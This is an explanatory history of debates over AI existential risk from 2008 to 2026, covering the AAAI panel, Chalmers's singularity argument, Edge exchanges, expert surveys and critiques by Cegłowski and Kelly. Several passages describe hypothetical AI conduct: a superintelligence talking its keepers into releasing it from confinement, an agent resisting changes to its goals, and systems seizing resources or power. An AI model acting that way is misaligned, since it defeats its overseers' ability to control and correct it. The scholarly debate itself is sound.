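Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when he set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, nearly all established AI researchers, such as Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist listed as a speaker at the 2006 Summit, was a member, but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was. In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the future of AI.

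The panel's members talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had met during a moratorium on a fast-advancing technique, while AI researchers openly called progress in their own field somewhat disappointing.

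The panel's 25 experts split into three groups, covering long-term concerns, short-term problems, and ethics and law. Overall, they were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the interim report does not explain why they did, and it gives no argument against any step in Good's reasoning. The closest it comes is the remark about disappointing progress.

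Some members asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and for research on its different forms, which would have made the disagreement easier to examine. There was also support for research on verifying how complex systems behave. The short-term group warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims and acts on what it learns, and it wanted defences developed before such an attack appeared. The ethics group asked how people would be affected by dealing with machines that appear to care about them.

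The 2009 panel's members responded to one another, but nobody was there to defend the view they rejected. Selman later described a mood of careful study without great urgency, in which the warnings came from outside the field and seemed "perhaps 'over-hyped'". Five years later, as Selman explains in *Intelligence Explosion*, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. If researchers were unworried in 2009 because progress was slow, it was reasonable for them to worry more when it sped up. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running Stanford project back to the panel.

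### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York and turned his interest into a paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He thought academics had neglected the subject, perhaps because it sounded so speculative, and he wanted opponents to have to say which step they rejected. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
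2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers concluded from these premises that there will be superintelligence. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

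He gave two arguments for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains is not obviously extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so they could probably improve an AI that came from one.

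The argument depends most on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve with each generation, as with r = 0.5 in the model of reinvestment above, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started.

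Chalmers also addressed the objection that there is no single thing called intelligence. His argument requires only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as science or warfare. He treated whether the link holds as a separate question, and found it more plausible for science than for happiness.

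He thought motivation was the factor most likely to stop the process, if anything did. People might refuse to build such machines, or the machines might not want to build successors. When he asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the government would try to prevent an intelligence explosion, they thought it would not, because a foreign power might then achieve one first.

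Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's view of values, an older form of the orthogonality thesis. He also took seriously Immanuel Kant's rival view, which implies that if full rationality brings morality with it, an intelligence explosion might also be a "morality explosion". He considered keeping AI inside a simulated world until people knew it was safe. He concluded that this could not hold a superintelligence, which would work out how to persuade its keepers to let it out, but that it might help with earlier systems, especially if they learned as little as possible about humans. AI companies later did nearly the opposite by training their models on vast amounts of human writing.

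### The 2012 symposium

The journal published 26 commentaries. In his 2012 reply, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four that described a singularity as likely, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were sceptical throughout.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the third premise. He argued that endless improvement does not guarantee superintelligence if the gains from each generation shrink fast enough. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each generation must beat the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but, as Chalmers recognised, a critic can still deny that each generation will improve by that much. His stronger reply was that even if better algorithms run out soon after the human level, a machine might still do in one second what hundreds of scientists did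 in the five years of the Manhattan Project, and it would be hard to deny that such a machine was superintelligent. It would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the project did, so this reply depends on hardware.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it appears on very few planets, but anyone who asks how hard it is must live on one of them. Human evolution therefore does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that the separate evolution of clever animals such as octopuses is better evidence, because it did not have to happen for anyone to ask the question. In the clearest concession of the exchange, Chalmers remained sympathetic to the evolutionary argument but gave it a secondary role and relied on brain simulation.

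Hanson challenged the whole picture of humans against machines, comparing it to the ordinary conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep their position and the young want to take it. Societies handle this with laws and contracts, and he thought they could handle AI in the same way. Chalmers answered that parents and children are roughly equal in power, that humans might have nothing to offer that much more capable machines would want, and that the history of indigenous peoples and invaders does not suggest that the stronger side will respect the weaker side's laws. The disagreement partly comes back to the foom debate, because one dominant machine could ignore the courts, whereas many machines that trade with one another would have a use for them.

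The symposium was the only one of the four gatherings where the main speaker, David Chalmers, answered nearly everybody, but much of what he answered did not address his argument. Of the seven firm sceptics, only three engaged with his premises in detail. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, treated the paper as a mystery story, and Chalmers complained that Dennett had taken it to be about his theory of consciousness. McDermott thought that environmental collapse deserved more attention, and Dennett thought the same of society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think about it, which would leave plenty of others to work on other problems.

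Chalmers was also mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument depended on it. The best test of the thesis came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose someone trains a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers. The superteacher could then train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and the human brain limits how far the process can go. A defender of the thesis has to explain why designing AI is different. The obvious answer is that a designer can change a machine's "brain", but this does not show that better designers would produce proportionately better machines.

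### Lanier and "The Myth of AI"

By 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and public warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had brought the subject into the news. Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes conversations among scientists, posted a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that November, with responses from 18 people.

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) criticised the story that algorithms are turning into a new kind of creature that will surpass people. He thought that AI "as a fake thing" was a greater threat than a real AI would be. He did not object to the technology itself. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognising faces, and he called such programs wonderful.

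Lanier's main example was automatic translation. For three decades, researchers tried and failed to find a compact set of rules for translating one language into another. In the 1990s, IBM and others succeeded by matching phrases in a new document against a huge collection of existing human translations. Slang and the news change daily, so the companies have to keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, who mostly don't know about it and are not paid. The service looks like a clever machine to users, but it would stop working properly without the translators, whose incomes are falling. Lanier contrasted them with the makers of buggy whips, whose product people no longer needed.

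In Lanier's view, the myth therefore hides both labour and responsibility. He compared AI to a god for whom people are told to build pyramids, when the work serves the priests. If "the AI" is doing something, nobody asks who owns the computers or who gains.

Lanier applied the same reasoning to existential risk. He imagined a cheap drone that can kill a person and that anyone can print at home. Teenagers or terrorists might send out thousands of them, or an AI might. He argued that the difference hardly matters, because the danger lies in the drones and society has to find a way to stop them spreading in either case. In his view, talk about rogue AI gives technologists an excuse to avoid that political problem.

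The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, objected that this is like saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) also answered several of the respondents. The physicist Lee Smolin had treated the case for concern as an extrapolation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued that way, and that both expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. The writer Kevin Kelly could not see why an AI would gain from making itself unalterable, and MIRI answered that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if nobody changes them. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that a clever machine would want power, and MIRI responded with the argument of claim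 4.

MIRI is right to object to Lanier that intelligence determines what anyone does with a weapon, and a capable enough system could find weapons that no regulator had thought of. But Lanier's point about labour still holds whether or not AI threatens humanity, because people supplied the data and someone decides whether to pay them for it.

### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author with Norvig of the standard AI textbook, began his response with a warning about confident predictions. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that the gap between such a dismissal and the breakthrough that disproves it can last for centuries.

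Russell then gave his reasons for concern, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces. People find it very hard to specify what they value, so a machine's objective may not match it. He also gave the argument of claim 4, about survival and resources. The most original part of his reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), explains why a small mismatch can matter a great deal. If a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

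Suppose a system controls 100 units of river water for a farm. It puts x units on the crops and leaves y in the river, so x + y = 100. The owner wants a good harvest and wants the fish to live, but gives the system only the harvest, which is 10√x tonnes, as its objective. Here n is 2 and k is 1.

| Water on crops (x) | Water left in river (y) | Harvest in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 80 |
| 81 | 19 | 90 |
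| 99 | 1 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The system uses all 100 units for the crops. The last one adds only half a tonne to the harvest, but the fish need the same water and the objective gives them no value. If the owner adds a term for the fish, say 5√y, the best choice becomes 80 units for the crops and 20 for the river, with a harvest of about 89 tonnes. That repair protects only what the owner remembered to include. If the system can also pump groundwater, and the objective leaves out the neighbours' wells, it has a reason to pump them dry.

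Russell qualified his claim with the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is less obvious when the system only has to reach a plausible target rather than a maximum. A system told to grow 80 tonnes needs only 64 units of water. But if it also has to be as sure as possible of reaching 80 tonnes, it has a reason to store the rest in case of a dry month. Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that a system will go to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, and that no real system does. A farm manager who isn't sure whether an empty river will ruin next year's soil would leave some water in it. But this caution protects whatever the harvest depends on, so it would protect the fish only by luck.

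Russell replied more directly to Brooks than to Lanier, and his argument is compatible with Lanier's. In the farm example, the owner wrote the objective and profits from the harvest, so Lanier can hold the owner responsible for the empty river. Russell's argument explains how the owner could empty it without meaning to. They differ over the drones. Lanier would control the equipment and thinks it hardly matters what directs it, but on Russell's account the choice of objective can make ordinary equipment, such as a farm's pumps, dangerous.

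### The 2015 Edge question

Edge followed this with its annual question for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?" The question's text, which Gizmodo's *Edge Asks the Intellects* reprints, mentioned the Lanier conversation. Nearly 200 people sent essays, and MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collected extracts from 32 by computer scientists and software engineers. Edge published the essays without a round of replies, so contributors mostly didn't address one another's arguments, and several of the best went unanswered.

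Brooks argued that people mistake performance for competence. A program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy does not know what a person who gave the same label would know. To conclude from such results that AI will take over, he wrote, is like seeing a better petrol engine and expecting warp drives. Norvig, eight years after his exchange with Kurzweil, criticised Good's argument for treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. He added that some mathematical problems need more computing power than anyone will ever have, however clever the solver. This constraint limits claim 1, but it applies to humans too.

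Others discussed human institutions. The computer scientist Danny Hillis wrote that people already build ambitious, partly independent systems, namely governments and corporations, whose goals never exactly match their designers' intentions. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, expected competition to force every large company and government to build general AI once it was cheap, and thought its motives would at first be those of its owners. Lanier might have agreed with both, but their essays also contain reasons to worry about alignment.

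Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI panel, gave the kind of explanation missing from its interim report. He wrote that an intelligence explosion requires a system to take four steps: run experiments on the world, discover new simplifying structures, design new computing methods, and give its creations the autonomy and resources to do the same. He knew of no system that had done all four, but could not rule out an explosion. He thought the danger lay in the last step, and proposed limiting what an automated designer can give the systems it designs. He said engineers limit the resources of new systems every day, and he regarded the idea of a "devious" system persuading people to give it more resources as science fiction.

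Chalmers had argued five years earlier that a superintelligence would talk its way out of any confinement. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Chalmers also thought that confinement could work for early systems, and the systems that engineers test every day are early ones. The remaining disagreement is over whether people would notice when a system had advanced past that stage (claim 5).

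## The 2016 dispute over what AI experts believe

The Edge essays gave individual opinions and didn't show what most AI researchers thought, but both sides still claimed the field's support. In 2015 the writer Ramez Naam listed researchers who doubted the danger, and Scott Alexander responded with a list of eminent researchers who took it seriously, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander warned that rival lists made the disagreement look sharper than it was, since most sceptics and most worried researchers agreed that a few people should start working on the problem, without panic or a ban on research.

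A list of experts who hold a view doesn't show how common that view is in the field. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out with a poll.

### Etzioni's poll

MIT Technology Review published the results as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Etzioni was annoyed by the alarming news coverage that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he distrusted the surveys that Bostrom used to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Etzioni complained that the book gave neither the response rates nor the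 wording of the questions, and that it relied heavily on data from Greece, where the philosophy conference had also met.

His criticism of the sample was fair. Müller and Bostrom had organised the two conferences whose attendees supplied about two-thirds of the 170 answers. That affected the results, because the groups differed in how much they worried. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%.

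Etzioni wanted to survey experienced AI researchers, so the AAAI sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. The question, which the Steemit post *Bostrom S.A.I.?* reproduces, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skills, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%.

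| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that, for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He took this as evidence that few experts saw a threat to humanity. He also argued that gloomy predictions tend to leave out what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents.

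### Dafoe and Russell's reply

On 2 November the magazine published a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had answered Etzioni's poll. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

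This was a fair objection to Etzioni's headline, but the figure Dafoe and Russell offered instead is weak. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. "On balance bad" also covers outcomes much milder than extinction.

Dafoe and Russell's argument about dates was stronger. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that answer as a sign that Russell saw no threat. Bostrom would probably have chosen it too, since he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little probability to late dates. Etzioni's results therefore matched Bostrom's, and Dafoe and Russell remarked that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. They answered the charge of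 neglecting AI's benefits by arguing that nuclear engineers can study meltdowns without forgetting that reactors produce electricity.

The poll also didn't record how likely the fellows thought each outcome was. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and a 60% chance that it would come later or never would naturally have answered "more than 25 years", as would a fellow who was certain it would take five centuries. All 54 people who gave that answer could have held the first view, and a 40% chance matters a good deal to someone worried about a catastrophe.

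Etzioni's response, printed under the article, was friendly and brief. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He listed three points of agreement: that people should avoid personal attacks, that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences, but did not address the objection that his data were about dates.

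Etzioni disagreed with Dafoe and Russell less than the headlines suggested. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over a period of 50 to 100 years, but that it was not urgent. Dafoe and Russell never said that superintelligence was close. They were concerned with how long preparation would take. They noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly described the problem of a machine pursuing badly specified objectives in 1960, and that nobody had solved it in the 56 years since. If solving it took that long again, 25 years' warning would be far too little.

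The fellows unanimously rejected the first range, and ten years later nobody has built a system that meets Bostrom's definition. Six fellows chose the second range, which runs to 2041, and their view no longer looks eccentric beside forecasts such as Patel's.

### The surveys led by Katja Grace

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the largest series of surveys to include the question Etzioni left out. She contacted researchers who had published papers at leading AI conferences, a selection rule that anyone can check. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered five conferences and a journal.

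All the surveys asked about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to assume that such machines would exist one day and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022 Grace also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a second version, the cause was "human inability to control" advanced AI systems. A third, added in 2023, covered only the next 100 years. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

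AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, which Grace wrote in 2025, gives the median answers.

| Year | Contacted | Replied | Response rate | "Extremely bad" | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 22% | 5% | no question |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5%; from loss of control, 10% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5%; from loss of control, 10%; within 100 years, 5% |

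The median was 5%, but answers varied widely. In 2023, between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question. AI Impacts reported that 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### How wording moves the numbers

The 10% in the table is odd. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but groups chosen at random should give roughly consistent answers. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause helps people imagine the outcome, which makes it seem more probable.

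The questions about dates had a much bigger inconsistency. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. The survey also asked some people when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined forecast was 2164. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 105 years apart. In the next year's survey, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the second date was 2116.

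Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how people are asked for them. Grace discusses a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues showed one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Grace doubts that this effect explains her results, because a person who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and many of her respondents gave 10% or 50%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't.

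In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reported "a very different story" from the familiar one of researchers fixated on the existential threat. This result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Grace's question measures how likely people think extinction is when asked about it, while the London question measures what comes to mind first.

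### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, raised the most common objection to the 15% response rate, which is that researchers who think AI risk is silly may never have opened the survey and would have given lower estimates of the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm.

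Grace had tried to prevent activists from skewing the results. Her 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and she paid respondents about $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few people left when extinction came up. The strongest evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure is that researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But it is slightly worrying that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as everyone else. For some of them, 5% may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

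Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher risks and earlier dates, so their lower response rate pushed the results toward lower risks and later dates. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Only 12 explained, and two objected to the likely consequences of such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present-day problems.

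About 2,700 people answered the "extremely bad" question in 2023, and at least half of them gave 5% or more. That is about 1,350 published researchers, or nearly 7% of the 20,000 whom Grace contacted. Nobody can know what the 85% who did not respond would have said. If they had all answered zero, the median would be zero, but about 1,350 researchers would still see a serious risk. Low response rates are common in this kind of work, and Grace puts the London survey's at 4%. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 and got a median answer of 2%.

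The choice of whom to survey matters as much as the response rate. Etzioni asked senior figures honoured by their colleagues. Grace asked people who had recently published, a group with far more young researchers. Müller and Bostrom included philosophers, who knew the argument for existential risk best but had often chosen to study it because they found it convincing. None of these groups is obviously the right one to ask, because designing a learning algorithm and judging how a superintelligence would treat people are different skills.

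### What a head count can show

Expert opinion is most useful when experts have made many predictions and learned from their mistakes, as weather forecasters do when they find out the next day whether it rained. No AI researcher has seen an AI cause an existential catastrophe, so none has had the chance to learn how often it happens, and surveying 2,778 of them doesn't change that. Their answers are also not fully independent, because they read the same papers and news.

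Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and treats them as rough estimates, but she defends the surveys. She argues that they disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which, if true, would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they admit it, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

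The first argument is hard to dispute, and it refutes Etzioni's headline if a 5% chance of extinction counts as a threat. The second is less certain, since the best available guess can still be too poor to justify an expensive policy. Either way, the surveys can't establish whether the five claims are true. One researcher may answer 5% because they think superintelligence is a long way off, and another because they think it is close and probably easy to align, and new evidence would affect their answers in opposite ways.

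### The latest surveys

The fourth round took place in 2024 and came out in 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Respondents answered before the sharp rise in AI abilities that METR has measured since March 2025, and opinions had probably changed by the time it was published, as they did after ChatGPT.

In November 2026 a different survey brought the debate back to policy. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2015 even the worried researchers on Alexander's list had mostly opposed this. The two groups differ, so the contrast does not show how many researchers changed their minds. Support for slowing down also does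 not reveal a researcher's p(doom). Some may want more time because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, while others who put the chance of extinction at 10% may oppose a pause because they expect a rival country to continue.

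## Technologists' case against an intelligence explosion, 2016–2017

In 2016 and 2017, three technologists argued that researchers' reasons for worrying about AI were bad: Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer; Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine; and François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. All three doubted that an AI could rapidly improve itself, and each received a point-by-point or critical reply.

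### Cegłowski on the claim

*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, published on Idle Words, is the text of a talk Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. It opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate a margin of safety. Cegłowski thought that people understood minds about as well as alchemists understood matter, with some real clues and no way to tell which ones were important. But such limited knowledge would prevent people from calculating a margin of safety as well as the danger.

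He listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needed: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many kinds of mind are possible, computers can become far faster, an artificial mind would work at computer speed, and it would want to improve itself. He parodied the conclusion with a story about a robot that tells jokes. While its designers are away for the weekend, it rewrites itself until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and everyone who hears it dies laughing.

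In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017), Matthew Graves corrected the last premise, explaining that Bostrom had argued that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent system would want it.

Cegłowski questioned whether intelligence brings power. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier, and that an AI on a server would have no body either. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the local emus, which scattered. Graves answered that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, send emails and hire somebody to catch the cat, and that people are easier to persuade than cats. He argued that repeated contests favour the side that learns, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. Rats are still plentiful,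 so his example shows a growing advantage but not a quick victory.

Cegłowski also doubted that an AI could improve itself. He argued that a brain surgeon cannot find the part of his own brain responsible for his skill, operate on it, and repeat the process until he is the greatest surgeon ever. He thought neural networks were as tangled as the brain, and saw no way to improve one except by retraining it on more data. Graves replied that a program can install an improvement and restart, or copy itself.

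Cegłowski also expected an AI to need a childhood, because it would have to learn from people at human speed, possibly for decades. Graves replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years sees 100,000 patients, about as many as Britain's National Health Service sees in 3.6 hours. A program that learned from a year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical experience.

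Graves was right about childhood, since companies trained language models on existing text and nobody had to raise one for decades. Cegłowski was right that progress would depend on enormous amounts of data, but he was too confident that AI could not help to develop AI. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. But writing code is only one part of designing a better AI.

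Two of the arguments support the case for worrying about powerful AI. Cegłowski pointed out that people can't even build a secure webcam, and asked how they could build a machine with flawless ethics on the first attempt. Graves agreed, and wanted researchers to aim for systems with limited tasks that could survive some mistakes. Cegłowski also described a brilliant roommate who did little but play *World of Warcraft*, and thought an AI might be equally idle. Graves accepted that people might be able to build an unambitious AI, but expected companies to pay for systems that get more done.

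### Cegłowski on the believers

The rest of the talk was about the people who hold the belief. Cegłowski called the belief a religion for atheists, who build a God instead of believing in one. Like other religions, it promises immortality, creates urgency and comes with requests for money. He feared that people who expected a superintelligence to take over the world would try to take over first themselves. His example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later ran OpenAI.

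Cegłowski judged ideas by their believers because he thought he was very easy to persuade. He used to drive home through the Vermont forest at night, listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. If visitors in strange robes gave him an unanswerable argument that a UFO was coming, he would trust his impression that they belonged to a cult.

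Graves objected that judging an idea without assessing its arguments works as well against true ideas as against false ones. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone could have replied that almost nobody does. Graves is right that the oddness of believers is weak evidence about what AI can do, at least for people able to assess the arguments. Cegłowski was mostly advising people who don't trust themselves to do that.

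His worry about how believers would behave applies even if they are right, and it has held up better than most of his technical arguments. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, said they keep building it because of competitive pressure.

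Cegłowski also thought that fear of superintelligence distracted people from surveillance and from the ways people use AI to exploit each other. He compared this to the physicists of 1945 worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. Graves expected attention to one danger to draw attention to related ones, but neither he nor Cegłowski offered evidence.

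Cegłowski seems to have said nothing new on the subject in public since 2024, but his talk still circulates. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it in June 2026.

Graves ended with five propositions and said that if he stopped believing any one of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. The easiest to check is that AI's self-improvement can become a feedback loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". According to METR, the length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled about every four months since March 2025. That doubling time is between the weeks and years Graves mentioned, and human researchers and new chips produced much of the growth.

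### Kelly's five assumptions

Kelly published his essay in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017, and it is now on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that fear of an AI takeover depends on five assumptions that have no evidence. The argument for existential risk does not require most of these assumptions.

| Assumption Kelly rejected | Does the argument need it? |
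|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate | No. Slower growth could reach the same level later. |
| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | In part. AI has to be good at enough of the tasks that bring power. |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | No. A very different mind could be as dangerous. |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No. The limit only has to be well above the human level. |
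| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Only in part. A very fast takeoff requires it to solve the problems of AI research quickly. |

Kelly's response to the third assumption may even weaken his case. He expected AIs to think in ways alien to us and considered this their greatest benefit. But if he is right, people have less reason to expect an AI to share their values.

On the fourth, he asked why humans could not already be at the maximum. Cegłowski had conceded that he saw no reason to think human intelligence was near the limit. A person who had only seen animals might think that nothing could outrun a cheetah, he argued, but a motorcycle can, and evolution had no direct way to produce one.

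### Is intelligence one quantity?

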